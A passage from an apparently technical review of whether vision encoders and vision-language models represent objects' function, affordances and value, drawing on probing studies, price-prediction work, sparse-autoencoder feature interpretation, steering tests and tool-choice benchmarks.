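DINOv2's score of −1.74 for "can be held" means that the probe's squared error was 2.74 times that of always predicting the average. A well-tuned probe would score about 0 if it found no useful information. Scores this far below 0 suggest overfitting, which is easy when each probe has 768 inputs and only 960 training photographs. DINOv2 also failed on brightness, a purely visual property. The study treats these failures as a mismatch between encoder and attribute, not as proof that the information is absent.

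The passes are not strong evidence of non-visual knowledge either. The animal labels come from each object's category, and the sizes come from a table of broad kinds such as mammals and vehicles, so a probe that recognises categories could pass on both. DINOv2 passed on only one affordance, whether a person could walk into a place, and annotators had labelled that affordance separately for each image.

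### Moving through a scene

*Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025) examined this kind of affordance in more detail. People looked at photographs of indoor and outdoor places. They pressed buttons to show whether each place seemed suited to walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating or climbing, according to the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025). The researchers compared these judgments with brain scans and with the internal activity of neural networks.

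Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes matched people's judgments of possible actions less well than they matched the objects present. Training on affordance labels or using language vectors centred on affordances brought networks closer to people's judgments, but no model fully reproduced them. An earlier presentation of the work, *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues, 2024), reported that seven visual properties together explained only about 20% of the variation in the action judgments. CLIP predicted the judgments better than networks trained on classification did.

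*Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception* found the same bias toward objects using a different task, in which people drew the path they would take through a photographed scene. Different people drew similar paths, so the photographs must contain cues to where one can go. But the networks' features matched the paths and the area of visible floor only weakly, depth slightly better, and the objects in the scene much better.

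DINOv2's positive score for places that a person could walk into suggests that a probe might still recover some information about possible actions. But such affordances seem to have little effect on the structure of these networks' representations.

Iris Groen, who led the Amsterdam team, attributes the gap to people's experience of moving through a physical world, which they connect with what they see. Convention may also contribute, which would help explain why language improves the match. Groen's example is a self-driving car that has to tell a bicycle path from a driveway. The car could physically drive on either, but a rule forbids it from using the bicycle path.

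## Whether models encode value: price, wealth and emotional appeal

A hammer's shape limits what people can do with it, but indicates much less about its price. "Value" also covers several properties, and researchers get the ground truth for them from different sources.

| Kind of value | Where the true values come from | How far appearance could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Sales records and receipts | Partly: size, materials and condition are often visible, but past owners and demand are not |
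| Wealth of the people who live in a scene | Surveys and censuses | Partly: houses and belongings are visible, but savings and debts are not |
| Beauty | Average ratings from people who looked at the picture | Almost completely, for the average viewer |
| Felt pleasantness | Average ratings from people who looked at the picture | Almost completely, for the average viewer |

People rated beauty and pleasantness from pictures alone, so a picture should in principle be enough to predict their ratings. But the raters also used what they already knew about the things pictured. A photograph of a gun is unpleasant mainly because of what guns do, so a model that predicts its rating may have learned something about guns, or may only recognise them.

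### Beauty and feelings

The strongest evidence that visual features predict felt value comes from *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025), which tested 180 vision models not trained to predict feelings. The main image set, OASIS, has 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. One group of volunteers had rated these for valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how strongly they stir the viewer), and another group had rated their beauty. A second set of 512 pictures of art, faces, landscapes and buildings had only beauty ratings.

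For each layer of each model, the researchers fitted a linear probe to all the pictures but one and predicted the average rating of the one left out. They repeated this for every picture, kept the model's best layer, and calculated

explained share = r² / r_split²,

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and r_split measures how well the average ratings from two halves of the volunteers agree. For beauty in OASIS, r averaged 0.746 and r_split was 0.989, so the models explained 0.557/0.978, or 57%, of the variation that any model could explain. These are the averages for 72 models trained on ImageNet's category labels:

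| Rating | Correlation | Explainable variation explained | People who matched the group average less well than the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, OASIS | 0.69 | 51% | 78% |
| Valence, OASIS | 0.66 | 45% | 17% |
| Beauty, OASIS | 0.75 | 57% | 74% |
| Beauty, second set | 0.67 | 61% | 100% |

The comparison in the last column favors the models, because the probes were trained to predict the average rating while each person reported their own taste. Probes fitted to one person's beauty ratings at a time had an average correlation of 0.43, with a range from −0.08 to 0.67. Some of that drop is expected, because one person's ratings are noisier than an average.

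The best vision-only model, trained on labels for 14 million images, explained 73% of the explainable variation across the four ratings. The best self-supervised model, trained without labels on about a billion images, explained 69%. The difference was not statistically significant, so labels were not essential. All 72 models outperformed their untrained copies on every rating, which shows that training was essential.

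The probes seem to depend heavily on what a picture shows. Conwell and colleagues compared 24 networks that had the same design and were trained on the same indoor photographs, but for different tasks. Networks trained to recognise objects and scenes predicted feelings better than those trained on other tasks, such as detecting edges or estimating depth. Simpler image statistics are less dependable. *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (2023) found that their success varied widely across twelve image sets.

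This could still reflect visual correlates. According to *The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World*, the human visual system responds most positively to natural scenes and living things, and more negatively to human-made objects. A probe that only separated forests from car parks would therefore predict some of the pleasantness ratings. But broad categories can't explain all of the models' predictions, because the models also predicted beauty within categories, with a correlation of 0.88 for faces and 0.45 for art.

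Conwell and colleagues also tested whether a probe for beauty works on other kinds of picture, a control that nobody appears to have run for danger. Probes trained on landscapes from one image set and tested on landscapes from the other reached correlations of 0.45 to 0.47. Probes trained on faces reached only 0.06 on average across the OASIS categories. If these encoders had a general concept of beauty, we would expect the face probes to do better. But their low correlation is only weak evidence against such a concept, because a probe trained only on faces may pick up signs of beauty that work just for faces.

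### What language adds

The best CLIP model explained 87% of the explainable variation, compared with 73% for the best vision-only model. CLIP had also been trained on far more images than most of the others, so Conwell and colleagues compared a family of models trained on the same 15 million captioned pictures. In two of the three model sizes, training on captions beat training on images alone by about four percentage points, and in the third it made no clear difference. Combining both kinds of training worked best in every size. In the largest, it beat captions alone by 12 points, but OpenAI's large CLIP was another 12 points ahead. Much of CLIP's lead therefore probably comes from its training images.

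Captions may help simply because some of them label beauty directly, as when people write "a beautiful sunset" under a photograph. If so, the result supports the language view only in a narrow sense, since the model learned which pictures people call beautiful and did not have to infer it from other facts.

Descriptions also lose much of what makes a picture appealing. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, used a program to caption each OASIS picture from its CLIP vector. A language model's vectors for these captions explained 39% of the explainable variation in beauty ratings, while CLIP's image vectors explained 85%. Better captions and a better text model raised the 39% to 60%.

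A model that predicts beauty ratings may also fail to relate beauty to other feelings as people do. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) compared human ratings of 347 images with ratings from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. In the models' ratings, images that scored high on beauty also scored high on awe and entrancement, but the human ratings showed no significant correlation between beauty and either feeling.

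### House and art prices

Price depends partly on facts outside the picture, so the most informative measure is how much photographs add to a model's price predictions once it has those facts. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (Hossain, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 52,917 Australian property sales, using CLIP's vectors for the photographs. *Deep Learning for Art Market Valuation* (Mei, Moses and colleagues, 2025) measured it for 53,351 sales at major auction houses, using encoders pretrained on general photographs. The second study trained on sales up to 2021 and tested on later ones.

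| What was sold | What the model already had | Measure | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 29 facts, including bedrooms, coordinates and local incomes | Error (lower is better) | 0.294 | 0.156 |
| Art, first recorded sale | Artist, medium, size, auction house and date | R² (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Art, sold before | The same, plus the last price | R² (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.78 |

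The photographs nearly halved the error for houses, even though the model already had location and size. A fairer estimate of what they add is much smaller, because a model that made better use of location, without photographs, reached 0.183 on the same data. Sixteen simple features taken from the written adverts, such as "recently renovated" and "has luxury finishes", brought the error down to 0.158, and the photographs may contain much the same information. CLIP also learned from captions, so the result can't show what a model would learn from images alone.

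For art, the gain from images on first sales is uncertain because it depended on the length of the image vector. Mei and colleagues tried several lengths with the same encoder, and the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, with the lowest worse than using no image. The network sometimes focused on signatures, which suggests that part of the benefit came from identifying the artist. Images added nothing for works with a known past price, presumably because that price already reflected how the work looks. Auction-house experts did far better on first sales. Their estimates alone gave an R² of 0.88, though they can also examine a work's condition and history.

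### Wealth from street scenes

In 2017, Timnit Gebru and colleagues estimated the income and voting patterns of US neighbourhoods from the cars visible in Google Street View. In *Measuring social, environmental and health inequalities using deep learning and street imagery* (2019), Suel, Polak and colleagues predicted income, education and health directly from street images, without using an explicit visual correlate such as cars. *Urban visual intelligence* later found strong links between street-view features and many aspects of life in seven US metropolitan areas.

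A recent successor, *Measuring Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status from Sky and Street* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2026), covers central Beijing. A network trained on ImageNet turned satellite and street images into vectors, and a second stage used these to predict average household income and seven other measures. The researchers then traced which visible features drove the predictions, including building density, greenery and the variety of façades. Their survey data gave incomes only for whole zones, so every neighbourhood in a zone received the same label. The model could therefore learn what richer areas look like, but the researchers could not use these data to test whether it distinguished a rich household from a poor one next door.

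*Predicting household socioeconomic position in Mozambique using satellite and household imagery* (Milà, Matsena and colleagues, 2024) studied individual households. Fieldworkers photographed roofs, walls, stoves and other parts of 975 homes. The images predicted an asset score, which counts building materials and possessions, better than they predicted income or spending. Some of those materials and possessions appear in the photographs, so the model did best on the measure closest to what was visible.

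Describing an image by its visible signs can also lose information about price. In Liu, Pang and colleagues' *CityLens* (2025), vision-language models scored street images on 13 visual attributes, such as greenery and façades, and a regression predicted house prices from the scores. The regression explained 4% to 24% of the variation in prices, depending on the model, whereas a specialised network explained 56%. The low figures show the limits of those 13 scores, and the models' image vectors may contain more information about price.

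All of these results are compatible with the correlate view. A probe for house prices can succeed by detecting marble worktops and good lighting, and a probe for income by detecting well-kept façades. An encoder that represented price more generally should represent an expensive kitchen and an expensive watch in partly similar ways. None of these studies tests that, because each predicts the price or wealth of only one kind of thing. One could test it by training a probe to separate expensive from cheap kitchens and then applying it to watches, keeping the camera and lighting the same throughout.

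### Separating price from its signs

Price can also be a poor measure of visual appeal. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?*, asked people to rank art prints in groups of six without knowing the prices. The 1,596 prints had sold for €10 to €395. Only 24.2% of the pairs within these groups differed in price, and people preferred the more expensive print in 34.7% of those, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, the prints always appeared in order from cheapest to most expensive, so a tendency to favour earlier pictures could explain the low figure.

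Three tests would separate price from its visible signs more directly: comparing originals with replicas, tracking goods whose price changed but whose appearance did not, and showing the same object in cheap and expensive settings. Researchers have run versions of the replica and setting tests, but apparently none that used a price probe on a vision encoder. Value is therefore less well tested than function or use.

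The replica tests so far concern authenticity. In *Deep neural network-based detection of counterfeit products from smartphone images* (2024), Garcia-Cotte, Mellouli and colleagues trained a network to tell genuine branded garments from fakes. It was right 99.71% of the time, excluding the 3.06% of cases it left unclassified. In an example from *AgentVista* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for pictures of genuine Dior trainers and correctly judged a pair to be counterfeit. The signs of forgery included poor stitching and misaligned stripes. Both successes depend on visible faults, and no probe could tell a perfect replica from the original.

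The same limit applies when a painting's price changes but its appearance does not. If it sells for $20,000 and later for $200,000, the same catalogue photograph has two correct prices. Mei and colleagues' records of repeated sales would be a good source of such cases. They would show how much of the price can't be predicted from the picture, but not whether the encoder represents the part that can.

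The setting test avoids this problem because the pictures differ while the object stays the same. Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, photographed a $2.43 necklace worn with formal clothes, worn in a recycling yard and laid flat with nobody in the picture, among other settings. Four vision-language models then estimated its price in separate sessions, about ten for each model and photograph. The table shows how many times higher the estimate was in the formal photograph:

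| Model | Compared with the necklace laid flat | Compared with the recycling yard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.96 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.87 | 1.23 (could be chance) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.28 | 3.57 |

The setting clearly affected the estimates, although one necklace can't show how large the effect is for jewellery in general. Telling the models to ignore clothing and setting reliably reduced the effect only for Claude, whose formal-to-yard ratio fell to 2.58. Letting these cues shift an estimate isn't always a mistake, since people in tailored blazers may well wear more expensive jewellery on average.

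The effect may also depend little on the vision encoder. When Lee replaced the photographs with written descriptions, all six models tested priced the formal version 2.2 to 3.9 times higher than the yard version. The descriptions of the jewellery also differed slightly, but a language model's associations between smart clothes and high prices could produce the whole pattern.

Testing the encoder itself would require many objects and no language model. One could train a price probe on watches photographed against a plain background, then place each watch in the same set of cheap-looking and expensive-looking scenes. The share of variation in predicted prices that lies between watches would be close to 1 if the predictions depended on the watch and close to 0 if they depended on the scene. A high share could still come from a probe that detects gold and polished steel. To rule that out, the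 test would need to include cheap gold-coloured watches and expensive plastic ones.

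## Whether the model uses what a probe can read out

A price probe that passed all the tests with watches would show that the encoder's vectors contain information about price. Whatever comes after the encoder, such as a classifier or a language model, might still not use that information, so anyone who claims that a model uses price has to name the later stage that uses it.

Suppose that the next stage computes a weighted sum v · z of the encoder's vector z, and that a probe finds price along the direction w, which has length 1. Shifting the vector by a distance α along w changes the sum to

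v · (z + αw) = v · z + α(v · w).

If v and w are at right angles, v · w is 0 and the sum stays the same whatever the price. Training may never remove this information, because it doesn't affect the model's errors.

### Removing and adding a direction

To test for use, a researcher can remove the direction from the vector,

z′ = z − (z · w) w,

run the later stages on z′ and measure what the model gets wrong that it previously got right. Or the researcher can add the direction, z′ = z + αw, which is called steering. If adding the direction for "used for cutting" to a picture of a spoon makes a vision-language model say that the spoon can cut, the later stages respond to that direction.

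Almost any large change to a vector does some damage, so both tests need a comparison with changes of the same size along random directions. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036, with a given vector, so removing it alters the vector by less than 4% of its length. Removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with the vector alters it by 30%. Without rescaling, the second direction could seem important just because removing it changed the vector more.

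Random changes to a model's representations sometimes produce the expected answer. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) found that large enough random changes could turn a count of one into zero, or a "yes" into a "no", apparently by damaging the representation of the object. They therefore excluded every strength at which random changes began to have this effect. Turning a count of one into two is better evidence, since damage alone is unlikely to add an object.

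Function poses a further difficulty because the direction for "used for cutting" may be little more than the direction for "knife". One test is to remove that direction and ask the model both what the object is and what it can do. If the model can no longer answer either question, it was probably relying on the category. If it still names the knife but no longer gives cutting as a use, the direction carries some information about use. If it still answers both questions, the result is hard to interpret, because a language model that can recognise a knife can infer from the name that it cuts.

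### Sparse autoencoders and the names of features

A probe can find only properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used, a small network turns an encoder's vector x into a longer list of features f and then rebuilds the vector from them:

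f = ReLU(A(x − b) + c), x̂ = Df + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts A, D, b and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_k,

where the first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second pushes most features to zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature. For CLIP, Stevens and colleagues expanded vectors of 768 numbers into 24,576 features.

The features come without names. Researchers usually run a large collection of images through the network, pick out those that activate a feature most and look for what they have in common. The result depends on the collection. Suppose that a feature responds to metallic shine. In a museum's photographs its top images might be swords and suits of armour, and a researcher would call it "weapon". In a department store's catalogue they might be watches and jewellery, and the same feature would become "luxury".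 A few other pictures would expose both errors:

| Image | If the feature is "shine" | If it is "weapon" | If it is "luxury" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished sword | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Gold watch | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Crumpled kitchen foil | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Wooden club | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Cashmere coat | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The foil may never appear among the top images because the swords are shinier. The club and the coat certainly won't appear there, so someone has to look for them.

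Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much such extra evidence helps. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation of a feature and two new images, and asked which image activated the feature more. The two images were similar overall but differed sharply on that feature. Some explanations included reconstructions, which are pictures decoded from the encoder's representation after turning the feature down or up. Raising the shine feature for a wooden spoon, for example, should produce a glossy spoon and not a dagger. These are the percentages of correct answers for features of DINOv3, where guessing would give 50%:

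| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongest images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strongest images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The written descriptions did worse than the strongest images in every column, although GPT-5.6-Terra had written them itself from those images. Images with low activation helped more than reconstructions, as one would expect from the foil and the club.

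In the workshop paper *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested automatic feature naming from start to finish. They showed GPT-4.1 images with and without a feature. It proposed a name, then used that name to predict whether the feature was active in new images. Guessing would give an F1 score of 50%. Increasing the number of examples from one to 24 raised the F1 score from 48.2% to 60.9% for synthetic faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% for tissue slides and from 63.4% to 69.7% for satellite images.

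Using only the images that activated a feature most strongly made the names worse on real photographs. On tissue slides the score was 63.6%, compared with 69.9% when the examples came from a wider range of activations. Meissen and colleagues explain that a feature for weak staining may be most active on empty slides, which have no stain. When they used probes trained on known facial attributes, the automatic names scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true names. The lower scores for autoencoder features may therefore mean that many of them can't be described in a short phrase.

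### Whether people understand the features

People have similar trouble. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic image made to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, while others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

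The researchers scaled the click scores so that a spot with average activation scores 50. They used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the most active parts of the images. Descriptions of other features would score about 0.19 on this measure. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Location | Match with images | Agreement between people | Confidence |
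|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained transformer, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Label-trained transformer, base | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident when naming DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest scores for location and agreement. Confidence in a name is therefore evidently a poor guide to whether it is right. Across the six models, features active in small, well-defined regions were easier to understand, but a model's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how understandable its features were.

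These scores would not catch the error with metallic shine. If the most active parts of the images show sword blades, "sword" will match them well, and several people may agree on it. There is also no accepted substitute for checking names one by one. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the usual quality measures for vision autoencoders, such as sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, and found that they correlated neither with one another nor with how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from its name.

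### Changing a feature inside the model

Once a feature has a name, changing it tests whether the model uses it in the way the name implies. Stevens and colleagues alter one feature, rebuild the vector and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, so that nothing else changes:

x′ = x + D(f′ − f).

In one example, a classifier using CLIP's features labeled a photograph "blue jay". Suppressing a feature that was active on blue feathers changed the label to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. In another example, suppressing a sand feature in DINOv2 made a program that labels image regions replace "sand" with "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels for other regions stayed much the same.

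Both changes are what one would expect from the names, and a probe could not have shown them. But Stevens and colleagues present selected examples rather than success rates over many images. Feathers and sand are also visible, so these examples do not test whether the model uses non-visual concepts.

Stevens and colleagues also found more abstract features in CLIP. One responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, the feature closest to the first responded most to lamps, and the feature closest to the second did not reliably pick out crashes. Stevens and colleagues conclude that language supervision produces such abstractions. They did not apply their intervention test to either CLIP feature, so we don't know whether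 anything later in the model depends on them.

The failure to find a match in DINOv2 is also only weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Earlier work described features for depth and perspective as unique to DINOv2, but *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports apparent counterparts in SigLIP. An autoencoder may also split one concept among several features. Fel, Kowal and Byun argue in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that this happens often. They found that most concepts in DINOv3 occupy two to four dimensions.

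### The 32,000 features of DINOv2

The most thorough inventory of DINOv2 so far is a dictionary of 32,000 features by Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. Their autoencoder describes each patch with only eight active features, yet it reproduces more than 88% of the variation in the vectors. To see which features a task draws on, they rewrote linear probes for that task in terms of the dictionary. If x is roughly the sum of the directions d_k, each multiplied by its activation f_k, then

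w · x ≈ Σ_k f_k (w · d_k),

and each term is one feature's contribution to the probe's answer.

Classification drew on a wide range of features. For many kinds of object, one important feature was active on the object itself and another, which Fel, Wang and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" feature, was active everywhere except on the object. Elsewhere features switch off when the researchers remove the object from the picture, so they are not background detectors. A person naming one from a heat map would probably mislabel it as "grass" or "floor".

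For segmentation, the task of outlining regions, all of the 50 most important features followed the edges of objects. Depth estimation relied on perspective lines, shadows, and changes in the fineness of texture. In an earlier post with the same title, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe another group of features, which appear only in the extra vectors that DINOv2 uses for the whole image. These features respond to lighting, motion blur and artistic style.

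None of these groups concerns function, use or value, but classification, segmentation and depth don't call for such features, so DINOv2 could still have them. A feature recognisably "for cutting" could be among the 32,000. To look for it with the same method, researchers could rewrite a probe for "used for cutting" in terms of the dictionary and check whether its largest contributions come from features for knives, scissors and saws, from a feature for thin edges, or from something that all cutting tools share.

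Other inventories of features have similar results. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* found features for people, animals, natural scenes, vehicles, clothing and textures in Gemma 3's vision encoder. Fel, Kowal and Byun found a group of directions in DINOv3 that follows a hand from wrist to fingertips while it holds an object. This is slightly closer to encoding use, but the directions represent the parts of the hand rather than what the object is for. The closest finding on value is still the CLIP neuron reported in 2021 that responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

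### When the language model already knows the answer

Asking a vision-language model what an object is for is a less direct test of its vision encoder than it seems. Once the encoder has made a corkscrew recognisable, the language model can use what it learned from text to answer that it opens wine bottles.

Replacing the picture with the object's name gives a text-only baseline. If the model answers as well from the word "corkscrew" as from the photograph, the photograph may have supplied nothing more than the name. A second baseline leaves out both the picture and the name, to identify questions that can be answered from their wording alone. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) used a similar check on questions about scenes described in words. Without the descriptions, most models did little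 better than chance.

Qin and colleagues also compared seven vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from. In most pairs, the two models were about equally good at judging whether, for example, a cat is an animal, and in each pair they arranged concepts in nearly the same hierarchy. Training on images had therefore added little information about categories. Qin and colleagues did not test information about uses, but a model that can learn from text that a cat is an animal can probably also learn that a corkscrew opens bottles.

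Knowing an object's name helps a model less when the object is unfamiliar, and hurts when the object is misleading. *PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of object. It gave 32 models a task and a picture of numbered objects, and asked which objects to use, with "none" as a possible answer. In the easy questions, a standard tool was present, such as a kitchen knife for cutting vegetables. Some harder questions included a broken tool, such as a cracked plunger. In the hardest, the usual tool was missing and the model had to improvise, for instance by turning a screw with a coin. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

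| | Standard tool | Broken tool | Improvised tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of five people | 91.7 | 90.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 36.8 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 93.0 | 22.9 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 45.8 | 36.1 |
| Grok 4 | 73.7 | 52.4 | 39.6 |
| Prismatic-7B | 7.0 | 56.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-5 and o3 matched people when the tool's name was enough and fell far behind when the name was misleading. We would expect this if their knowledge of a tool's use came from the language model. Prismatic-7B had the best model score on broken tools only because it tended to answer "none" to everything, so the middle column is hard to interpret without the other two.

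All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. It is unclear from the scores which part of a model failed. The encoder may have missed the crack in the plunger, or it may have encoded the crack and the language model failed to use it. Testing whether a probe can detect cracks from the encoder's vectors would distinguish these cases. People often write about using a coin as a screwdriver, so a model may choose the coin without seeing that its edge fits the slot. An invented tool without a name would be a better test.

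*Beyond APIs* (2026) tests naming tools and choosing them as separate tasks. Models first list the tools in a cluttered scene, then select the right ones for a job such as gluing broken pottery, with other tools present as distractions. A model that lists every tool correctly and still selects the wrong ones recognizes the tools but has trouble with their use.

A model's answers about an object's uses also vary for reasons unrelated to the object. In a revised study, *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, Farzulla (2026) asked two models to describe objects and their uses from the point of view of different people, and also varied the wording of the question. Changing the person did not clearly alter one model's answers more than rewording did, and in the other model rewording mattered more. In an earlier set of answers, a dining table was a surface for meals to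 a neutral observer and a "barrier" to a security guard, but such differences may not show that a model grasps how affordances depend on the user. Farzulla had withdrawn stronger claims from the first version after discovering that 363 of 3,213 answers from one model were empty lists, most of them from the prompt to answer as a chef.

### Prompts that change the image representation

Language can also affect the image representation. In many vision-language models, the encoder's vectors pass through the layers of the language model together with the words. If the question comes before the image, those layers can alter the image vectors in response to it, although the encoder's output stays the same.

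Song and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL3 on pictures of a few coloured shapes. They asked questions such as "How many shapes are green?" and trained a probe on each object's vectors to predict whether the question was about that object. In Qwen, the probe's accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance when the prompt was empty or only described the objects.

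They then averaged the difference between an object's vectors when the question was about that object and when it was not. Adding this difference to a blue cross's vectors could make the model count two green shapes when there was only one. Such changes worked about 60% of the time for counting and almost always for yes-or-no and spatial questions, while random vectors did consistently worse. The difference computed from one task usually worked on the others, and it also worked on ordinary photographs, so it seems to be a general mark of relevance.

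In later layers, a prompt about shape also moved each object's vectors further along the direction for its shape, and a prompt about colour did the same for colour. When Song and colleagues froze the vectors of the object being asked about from a given layer onward, the model became less confident of the right answer, which is evidence that it uses these changes.

The tests covered only colour, shape and position, but the result matters for any probe of function inside a vision-language model. Suppose the prompt asks which object can cut, and a probe trained on the knife's vectors detects "used for cutting". The probe may be detecting a signal of relevance that the question added to those vectors. To find out what the image contributed, one would have to take the vectors straight from the encoder or place a neutral prompt before the picture.
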